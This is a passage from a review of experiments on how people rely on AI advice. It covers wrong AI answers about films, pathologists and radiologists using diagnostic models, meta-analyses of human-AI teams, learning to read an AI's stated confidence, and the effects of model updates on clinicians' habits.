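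None of these experiments shows whether people follow good advice more closely than bad advice. An average weight of 0.45 could come from someone who moves 45% of the way toward the advice every time, or from someone who adopts good advice and ignores bad advice. To study how people respond to wrong advice, researchers need enough cases in which the machine is wrong.

### Advice that is nearly always wrong

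Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always answered incorrectly. Few online texts mention these details. Participants could always decline to answer.

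In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people with it declined 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

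| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, with payments | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, repeated | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, repeated, with payments | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, with payments | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

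The advice led people to wrong answers even on questions they would have got right on their own. In the third row, people gave 40 wrong answers per 100 questions without AI and 87 with it. Of the 47 extra wrong answers, 30 correspond to questions people would otherwise have declined and 17 to questions they would otherwise have got right.

In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were more confident but less accurate. People without AI or payments rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10% right. If the ratings are read as rough probabilities, the people without AI were calibrated on average, and the people with AI were overconfident by about 66 points.

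Payments made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment that measured confidence, people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.4 when it was not. When the researchers repeated the experiment and reminded people of the payments before every question, the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. The researchers predicted that payments would cause a smaller increase in declined questions among people with AI than among people without it, but none of the three experiments supported this.

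Even so, people with AI did badly under the payment rule. In the fourth row, they gave about 16 right and 76 wrong answers per 100, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

### What engineered errors can show

The film experiments separate reliance from good sense, because following the advice could hardly ever help. In ordinary use, a person who adopts a model's answer without checking it may simply know that the model is usually right. But the same feature prevents the experiments from showing how often AI harms decisions in practice. That depends on three quantities:

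share of decisions spoiled = share of advice that is wrong × share of those cases the person would have got right alone × share of these in which the person follows the advice

An experimenter who makes nearly all the advice wrong fixes the first quantity and can measure the other two. But people may follow advice differently when it is usually right. They may check it less because they have come to trust it, or they may notice a rare error more easily because it looks odd. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the AI is usually right. All their questions were about films, and the stakes were a few cents.

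*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that used the model's actual predictions, including its errors. Pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without the model's prediction, in random order. Of the 5,264 diagnoses made with the model, 120 (2.3%) involved a wrong prediction. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction.

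Pathologists agreed with the model's wrong predictions in 93 cases, a rate of 77.5%, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without the model. The wrong prediction turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times, while 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right. A study that reported only the agreement rate would have overstated over-reliance by counting the 81 cases as harm.

The trial's counts also imply that under-reliance led to far more wrong diagnoses than over-reliance did. In about 366 cases, the pathologists reached a wrong diagnosis after seeing a right prediction. With the model's help, they were right in 4,804 cases, or 91.3%, but the model's prediction was right in 97.7%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it.

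### Experts with a model that is often wrong

A less accurate model can do more damage. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with a model's prediction on the screen. The model was real, but most of the images came from different collections than its training data. Its predictions were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

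The experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points with the model's help. But a laboratory also needs to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, because direct DNA sequencing is unreliable below that level. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the model, the expert switched to the model's side of this threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. These 38 harmful switches made up 7% of all the estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

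These results are compatible because one concerns average error and the other concerns decisions. An expert who moves her estimate from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% cuts her error by 10 points, but her decision about sequencing stays the same. Moving from 27% to 23% when the truth is 28% adds only 4 points of error but changes the decision. A hospital that looked only at average error would miss the decisions that got worse.

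The 7% is also an uncertain estimate of the model's influence. The round with the model always came second, and no group repeated the task without it. Experts who look at the same image twice often give different answers, so some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold anyway. Practice might also explain some of the improvement in average error, though the researchers left two weeks between the rounds to limit this effect.

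The same problem affects the estimate of reliance. A regression of the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their first estimates and 0.44 to the model's predictions. Some of that 0.44 would appear even if the experts had ignored the model, because a second look at an image and the model's prediction both give new information about the truth and so would tend to agree. The experimenters' other measure of reliance counts any change as partial reliance, even a change away from the advice. An expert who first says 30%, sees a prediction of 40% and then says 20% gets a score of 0.33, whereas the ordinary weight on advice would be −1.

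Comparisons between conditions are more informative because these problems affect both sides. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. With the model present, average reliance on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. There were 19 spoiled answers in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. More experienced experts relied on the model less.

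### Two studies of how professionals combine evidence

In theory, an expert should rely more on a model's prediction when it is more accurate and when its evidence overlaps less with her own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professional radiologists do this. The radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved their diagnoses, but the AI prediction did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident AI predictions tended to improve diagnoses, but uncertain ones tended to make them worse.

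The researchers compared the radiologists' probabilities with those Bayes' rule would give and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same X-ray.

These errors don't simply cancel out. In the earlier example of a doctor and a model who both say 80%, the right combined answer was 80% if they had seen the same shadow and 94% if their evidence was independent. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as new but gives it half weight arrives at 89%, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. If the AI instead says 20% based on independent evidence, she should move from 80% to 50% but stops at 67%.

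Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct one error and make the other worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence properly, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

Bayes' rule also takes the expert's own evidence as given, but how much evidence she collects may depend on the machine. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Some recruiters received AI recommendations, whose accuracy he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, were more likely to accept its recommendation, and were less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI.

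A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if people check its answers less, as an invented example shows. Suppose a recruiter with a 75% accurate model checks every application. Per 100 applications, she corrects 14 of the model's 25 errors and spoils 2 right answers, so she gets 87 right. With an 85% accurate model, she stops checking and gets 85 right. If people behaved this way, the curve that Sühr and colleagues measured in their knapsack experiment would slope downward over some range. Whether effort falls fast enough to cause this probably depends on how tedious the checking is and what people lose by being wrong.

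### Pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

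People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). In a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points higher than people alone, but 2.3 points lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

The relevant comparison depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital wants to know whether AI improves the doctor's diagnoses. If the hospital could use the AI alone, it also wants to know whether adding the doctor helps. When people and AI are about equally good, this second comparison is slightly biased against joint decisions, because chance affects both measured scores and the researcher uses the higher one as the baseline.

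Real differences between the experiments, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation in their results, so the average describes few of them well. The most important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. The joint result beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI's when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study in which the AI was 73% accurate in each task. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. In classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

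The scores support this for the bird task. People who follow 73% accurate advice without being able to tell when it is right can't score above 73%, so a score of 90% requires good judgement about which advice to follow. The 69% score in the hotel task doesn't require such judgement, because someone who followed a random 91% of the advice and reversed the rest would get the same score. But people could also score below a more accurate AI more often without being poor judges of its advice, because it makes fewer mistakes for them to correct.

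Results also varied with the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average (g = 0.19), but this gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Explanations of the AI's advice and statements of its confidence made no significant difference overall. The experiments differed in many ways, so comparing them doesn't prove what caused the differences in results.

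Later work has questioned how general the loss is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. The average g was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

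The contrast was larger in studies where the AI explained its advice, with g at 0.30 when people got feedback and −0.31 when they didn't. Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. But the 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and no study in the data randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Most experiments therefore describe how people treat an unfamiliar machine whose record they can't see, while people who use a model at work may learn over months how it behaves.

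### Older experiments and the models of 2026

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used traditional AI, such as image classifiers, rather than systems that generate text. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis with authors from the same team, has many more results and similar averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, from 171 results). This loss looks larger than the 2024 estimate of −0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap. Fewer than one in ten of the results included a test of the AI alone, so most studies still can't show whether the person added anything.

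The pattern from the 2024 analysis suggests that losses will grow as models improve, since AI is now better than people at more tasks, if people treat better models as they treated the old ones. If people instead learned to accept nearly all of a very accurate model's advice, the joint result would approach the model's own accuracy and the loss would shrink. The lung pathologists had not learned to do this with a model that was right 97.7% of the time.

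Rates of harm generalise less well than patterns of behaviour because they depend on how often the model is wrong. In the tumour-cell experiment, where the model was often wrong on unfamiliar images, 7% of estimates were spoiled, compared with 0.2% in the lung trial. Marcoccia and colleagues also put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the hardest question wrong, which asks what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others. Someone who always followed their advice might well have scored higher than someone working alone, but would have had little reason to doubt the wrong answer about the vehicle.

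## Experiments on whether people learn when to rely on a machine

People who use a model at work can often compare its advice with what happens afterwards, unlike participants in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Whether their reliance then moves closer to what the model's accuracy warrants depends largely on how much they can learn about that accuracy from the outcomes.

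### Learning what a machine's confidence means

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a machine that misstates its confidence. Each of the 200 participants watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, a simulated AI predicted which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. Participants immediately saw whether their judgement was correct and earned one cent each time it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the stated confidence meant.

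The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. In the overconfident pattern, for example, answers with 70% confidence were right only about a quarter of the time. In the reversed pattern, confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

| Pattern of confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
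| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first ten trials with the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which two numbers describe a person's view of the machine. One is her general trust in it, and the other is her sensitivity to its stated confidence:

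log-odds of believed accuracy = trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 at a probability of 50% and positive above it. Someone with a trust of 0 and a sensitivity of 1 expects the machine to be right exactly as often as its confidence indicates. The researchers estimate that participants started with an average trust of 0.60 and sensitivity of 0.69. A person with those values expects an answer the machine gives with 80% confidence to be right 83% of the time.

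After each trial, trust and sensitivity change in proportion to the surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the believed accuracy. After errors by the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. If this AI's answer with 80% confidence turns out to be wrong, the surprise is −0.83, so trust falls to 0.22 and sensitivity to 0.63. The person now expects the next answer with 80% confidence to be right 75% of the time, down from 83%. By the last trial, average trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. The model correctly predicted 75% of participants' individual judgements.

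The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. In the model, their final sensitivity was about zero, which suggests that they stopped using the AI's confidence but did not learn to reverse it.

In some ways the task was easier than real work. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of them correctly. Even the standard AI was poorly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because the answers it gave with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. A doctor also has to weigh her own opinion against the machine's, and she may wait months to find out who was right.

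### Caution after confident errors

People may also have to relearn how reliable a machine is when its performance changes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants 60 made-up questions, each with a simulated system's answer and its confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. Some saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the system answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions.

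These participants largely recovered their ability to judge the system but kept betting less. After the 40th question, they judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen no confident errors, but they bet 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8. Longer runs of errors impaired judgement more. People who had seen nine confident errors judged 72% of the answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after it. Correct answers that the system gave with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

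Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust in the system. But participants bet on their own judgement of whether the answer was right or wrong, so a low bet may mean that they doubted their ability to tell. Betting low cost them money, because a correct judgement won as much as an incorrect one lost. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for every cent bet, and so should always bet the maximum.

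The caution also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors occurred only in trivia questions or only in maths questions, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that type and by 0.5 cents on the other. This wider caution would be reasonable if the same fault affected both types, but it could also lead a doctor who has seen a model fail on one disease to reject good advice about another.

### When luck hides the machine's accuracy

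Prompt feedback is less useful when luck decides most outcomes. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 participants played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against other people. An algorithm searched for patterns in the opponent's play and recommended a move. Players chose a move, saw the recommendation, and then kept or changed their choice.

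Players who always followed the advice would have won 35.2% of rounds instead of 30.8% and lost 30.6% instead of 35.3%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, they would have scored about 52 points over 50 rounds, where 50 points is a tie. Luck alone typically moves such a score up or down by about 6 points, so one game could not reliably show a player that the advice was good.

When the advice contradicted their first choice, players rejected it 49% of the time in the first half of the game and 51% in the second. They scored 50.1 on average, so they gained little of the advantage the advice offered.

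Players rejected the advice less often later in the game if following it would have won more of the first five rounds (a correlation of −0.29). Early errors made later rejection more likely, but this correlation became statistically clear only when the researchers counted at least the first 15 rounds. The gap between players who rejected little advice and those who rejected a lot widened during the game, though it should have narrowed if all of them had been learning how good the same algorithm was.

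Players also judged the algorithm more strictly than they judged themselves. After following its advice, they rejected the next recommendation 21% of the time if they had won, 28% if they had drawn and 33% if they had lost. After rejecting its advice, they rejected the next recommendation about equally often if they had won (55%) or drawn (56%), and less often if they had lost.

### Stated beliefs that do not change

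People's choices are only indirect evidence of what they believe about a machine. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 participants reported these beliefs after every trial. The participants completed ten trials each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, they saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then said how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future.

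People's stated beliefs did not change in 67.3% of trials. On average, beliefs moved about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, but those that did change moved about 95% as far as it prescribes. An average that suggests everyone learns too slowly can therefore result from people often not updating and occasionally updating by about the right amount.

Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a person learned nothing. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten trials. By Bayes' rule, another right answer should raise her estimate only to 73%, and she may not bother to move the slider she uses to report it. A wrong answer should lower it to 64%, which is harder to ignore. People were more likely to change their stated belief when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

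### Continued reliance on a poor algorithm

People also need to know how accurate their own predictions are. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast share prices 30 days ahead from a graph of the past year. The students made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast and then submitted a final one. Each student worked with either a good algorithm, whose average error was 4.9%, or a poor one, whose average error was 18.4%, and the instructions included that figure.

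Some students first practised on ten graphs and then saw either their own results or both their own and the algorithm's. Their average error during practice was about 8%, so the good algorithm was more accurate than they were and the poor one less accurate. Nobody received feedback during the main task. The table shows how much weight students put on the advice when they could submit any number.

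| Results shown after practice | Weight on good algorithm | Weight on poor algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Student's own | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Student's own and the algorithm's | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Students who had not practised relied on the poor algorithm almost as much as others relied on the good one, although the poor one's stated error was nearly four times as large. Students who had practised relied much less on the poor algorithm but no more on the good one, even though they could tell that the good one was better than they were. When students had to choose between their own forecast and the good algorithm's, practice that showed them their own results reduced the share who chose the algorithm's from 62% to 48%. They may have done better than they expected, and so gained confidence in themselves.

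The poor algorithm made the students' final forecasts worse even after practice. In the version where they had to choose, students who had seen only their own results chose the algorithm's forecast 20% of the time, and their average error rose from 6.6% to 7.8%.

It can be right to give some weight to a worse forecaster. If the students' typical error was 8, the algorithm's was 18.4, and the errors were independent, the averaging formula for the sales planner would give the algorithm a weight of about 0.16, almost exactly what the students gave it. But errors in two forecasts of the same share price are correlated, because both forecasts miss the same unexpected news. Once the correlation reaches about 0.43, the algorithm should get no weight. The students could not discover this because they never saw how their combined forecasts had turned out.

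### Outcomes that depend on the treatment

Doctors do see outcomes, but their own decisions affect those outcomes. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the 60 patients as high in sensitivity to a new drug and the other 30 as low. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

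The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Physicians' rating of effectiveness (0–100) | True effectiveness |
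|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated more of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and at the end still believed that the drug worked better for those patients.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look right. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the patients with the high label would recover, compared with 48% of those with the low label, only because more of the high-label patients got the drug. A physician who remembered how many patients of each kind had recovered would think that the AI had classified them well. To find the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each group. But the average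 physician treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so the two recovery rates would typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance.

The physicians had better evidence against the drug in the second experiment. Most of the untreated patients recovered, whereas only about 2% would have if the drug had raised the recovery rate by 68 points. The physicians' ratings for highly sensitive patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Perhaps the physicians judged the drug by the treated patients alone.

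In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Their ratings did not predict how they treated patients, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

The experiments don't show that physicians would ignore the evidence in their own specialty. The participants knew only what they learned from the task about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification can be sensible in that situation. In an earlier study, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers did not explicitly attribute to an AI, so the cause may be labels in general rather than anything particular to AI.

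A physician could test the labels by treating some patients labeled low and leaving some labeled high untreated. This harms no one when the patients are fictitious, but with real patients it would mean withholding a drug from some of the people the AI predicts would benefit most.

### Influence in both directions

The machines in these experiments did not learn from the people who used them. Glickman and Sharot studied influence in both directions by training a model on slightly biased human judgements. The model amplified the bias, and people who then used the model became more biased themselves.

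A model can amplify a bias just by being consistent. Suppose doctors call 55 of every 100 borderline scans abnormal. A model that can't tell these scans apart and always gives the more common label will call all 100 abnormal. If doctors who use the model then move a fifth of the way toward its rate, they will call 64 abnormal.

People can misjudge a machine's accuracy when their own judgement has shifted toward its predictions. A doctor who rarely receives confirmed diagnoses may judge a model by how often it agrees with her. If her judgement has shifted toward the model's, they will agree more often, and she may conclude that the model has become more accurate.

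### What an update does to learned habits

Even a doctor who has correctly learned a model's strengths and weaknesses may have to relearn them when developers replace it. Suppose that each month a model is right on all 50 chest X-rays but on only 30 of 50 hand X-rays. The doctor learns to accept its answers for chests and to read the hands herself, which she does correctly 45 times out of 50. Together they get 95 of the 100 right. The developers then release a model that is more accurate overall, with 45 of each kind right, or 90 in all instead of 80. If the doctor keeps dividing the work the same way, the joint score falls to 90.

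An update to a model is compatible with users' habits if it is still right in the cases where the old model was right. For clinical risk scores, Ötleş and colleagues defined rank-based compatibility using pairs of patients, one who has the outcome and one who does not. It is the share of pairs the old model ranked correctly that the new model also ranks correctly. The AUROC doesn't measure this. Suppose the old model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and the new one corrects all 20 mistakes but reverses 20 of the other pairs. The AUROC is still 0.80, but the compatibility is 0.75.

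Developers can include this measure in training. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ötleş and colleagues did this and made updates more compatible with little loss of AUROC. But that work assumed that the old and new models use the same kinds of data. Siddappa and colleagues studied updates that add data available for only some patients.

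A study used records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate a model that predicts, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital will admit. One update retrained the model on the same kinds of data, and the other retrained it with laboratory results added, which were available for 83% of visits. Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk of admission on an alert list.

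| Share of admitted patients on the alert list | Retrained on old kinds of data | Laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|
| All admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Those without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The update with laboratory results found more admitted patients overall but missed nearly all of those who had not had tests. The pattern was the same in a second hospital's records, where the share of admitted untested patients found fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Doctors order tests for patients who look ill, so the new model gave untested patients lower risk estimates. These patients were at lower risk on average, and the new model was better calibrated for them than the retrained model. But it was no better at telling which of them the hospital would admit.

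Siddappa and colleagues did not study clinicians, so we can only infer the effect on clinicians' decisions. A nurse who had learned to use the old list might check it for untested patients who need attention. After the update, the list would include far fewer of these patients, though nothing about them had changed. If she took a patient's absence from the list as reassurance, the better model could delay that patient's care.

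Training for rank-based compatibility helped only partly, raising the share of untested admitted patients who were on the list from 4.2% to 11.3%. Reserving the same share of the list for untested patients as they had before worked better, raising that figure to 18.7%. The share of all admitted patients who were on the list was then 38.1%, almost as high as without the reservation.

### Telling learning from habit

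How often people follow a machine doesn't show whether they have learned when to rely on it. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, participants with the standard AI accepted 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 90% and 18%. The AI was right half the time, so total acceptance fell from 60% to 54% even though participants had become much better at judging which answers to accept. A company that tracked only total acceptance might have thought that its staff were losing trust in a useful tool.

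Growing reliance is good evidence of learning if people accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice. If they accept more of both, they may have stopped checking, or they may have correctly learned that the machine is usually right without being able to tell when it is wrong. In the second case, their reliance should fall if the machine gets worse.

After an update, a hospital can check whether doctors' reliance follows the model's record by comparing their decisions with later confirmed diagnoses, separately for each kind of case. In the X-ray example, the new model makes five errors a month on chest X-rays, where the old one made none. If the doctor soon starts checking chest X-rays again, she probably relied on the old model because of its record. If she still accepts every answer after many confirmed errors, she is following the new model out of habit, even though the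 old one had given her good reason to trust it.

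## Experiments on ways to improve reliance

A hospital whose doctors accept too many of a model's mistakes can display the model's confidence, explain its answers, ask doctors to decide before they see the advice, or show the advice only in some cases. Any of these could reduce the number of mistakes doctors accept just by making them accept less advice, right or wrong. If the advice is right 75% of the time, there are three right answers for every wrong one, so a method that makes doctors reject 15 more of every 100 wrong answers helps only if they also reject fewer than 5 more of every 100 right ones. If the advice is right 95% of the time, rejecting even one more of every 100 right answers outweighs the same gain, so methods have to be more selective as models improve.

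### Showing the machine's confidence

People can use a calibrated confidence figure to judge which answers are more likely to be right. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers picked profiles that spread the model's confidence evenly between 50% and 100%, so the model was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own. After each of their 40 predictions, they chose between their own answer and the model's, and some also saw the model's confidence.

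Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when confidence was below 60%. Participants who did not see the model's confidence relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. So the display made reliance more selective, but final accuracy did not improve significantly.

The participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, which helps explain why the experiment didn't detect a gain. A calibrated model is right more often than not even when its confidence is only 55%, so overriding it helps only if the person has information the model lacks. When the model's confidence was very high, people already agreed with it in most cases. But each of the eight versions of the experiment had only nine participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

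### Fitting the machine's confidence to the person's

People may also struggle to use an AI's confidence when it is calibrated but fits badly with their own, as the theorem on human-aligned calibration implies. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, stated their confidence that a card drawn at random from the pile would be red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. A correct final guess earned a point worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

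The researchers controlled how well participants' confidence aligned with the AI's by choosing which cards each group saw. Some participants saw misleading samples, so that among piles to which the AI gave the same probability, the ones that looked redder to them contained fewer red cards. The alignment error in the table is the largest drop in the true chance of red between two situations in which neither the person's confidence nor the AI's dropped.

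| Cards shown | Participants recruited | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 99 | 0.06 |
| Sample that exaggerated differences between piles | 100 | 0.10 |
| Misleading sample | 102 | 0.20 |
| Misleading sample, AI's probabilities corrected | 100 | 0.12 |

When people's first guess was wrong, those with fair or exaggerated samples ended up with the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those with misleading samples. But these groups saw different cards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's confidence.

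The corrected version does isolate the effect of recalibration. The researchers used data from another 302 people to recalibrate the AI separately for each level of human confidence, then gave its new probabilities to people who saw the same kind of misleading samples. These people chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often than those given the original probabilities, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence was strong only for people whose first guess was right, with odds of over 100 to 1 in favour of an improvement, compared with 2.6 to 1 for those whose first guess was wrong. The correction helped people keep good guesses without making them worse at fixing bad ones, but the gain was small.

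The theorem limits how well a rational player can do. That limit hardly differed between the groups, so the theorem doesn't explain the larger differences in their actual scores.

### Confidence that drifts

Recalibrating a machine to people's confidence works only as long as a given level of confidence keeps indicating the same accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that this relationship can change when people see an AI's confidence. They asked 270 people recruited online to make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. The participants' own predictions were right about 64% of the time throughout.

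While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's average confidence, and part of this shift remained after they stopped working with it. The shift was smaller when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made the decision while they watched.

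This harms calibration because people's confidence moves toward the AI's but their accuracy doesn't. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence made their overconfidence worse. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points, and by 14 points if her confidence rises to 78%. If she follows whichever of them is more confident, she will then overrule an AI that is 75% confident, which she would have followed at 72%.

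Among people who received advice from the AI, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence more often failed to follow correct advice and were less accurate in the end. They also followed wrong advice less often, as would be expected if they had simply become more confident. These are only correlations. All the participants worked with the AI in the middle stage, so practice might also account for some of the shift.

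### Explanations

Developers often explain a model's answers in the hope that people will notice when the reasoning is bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

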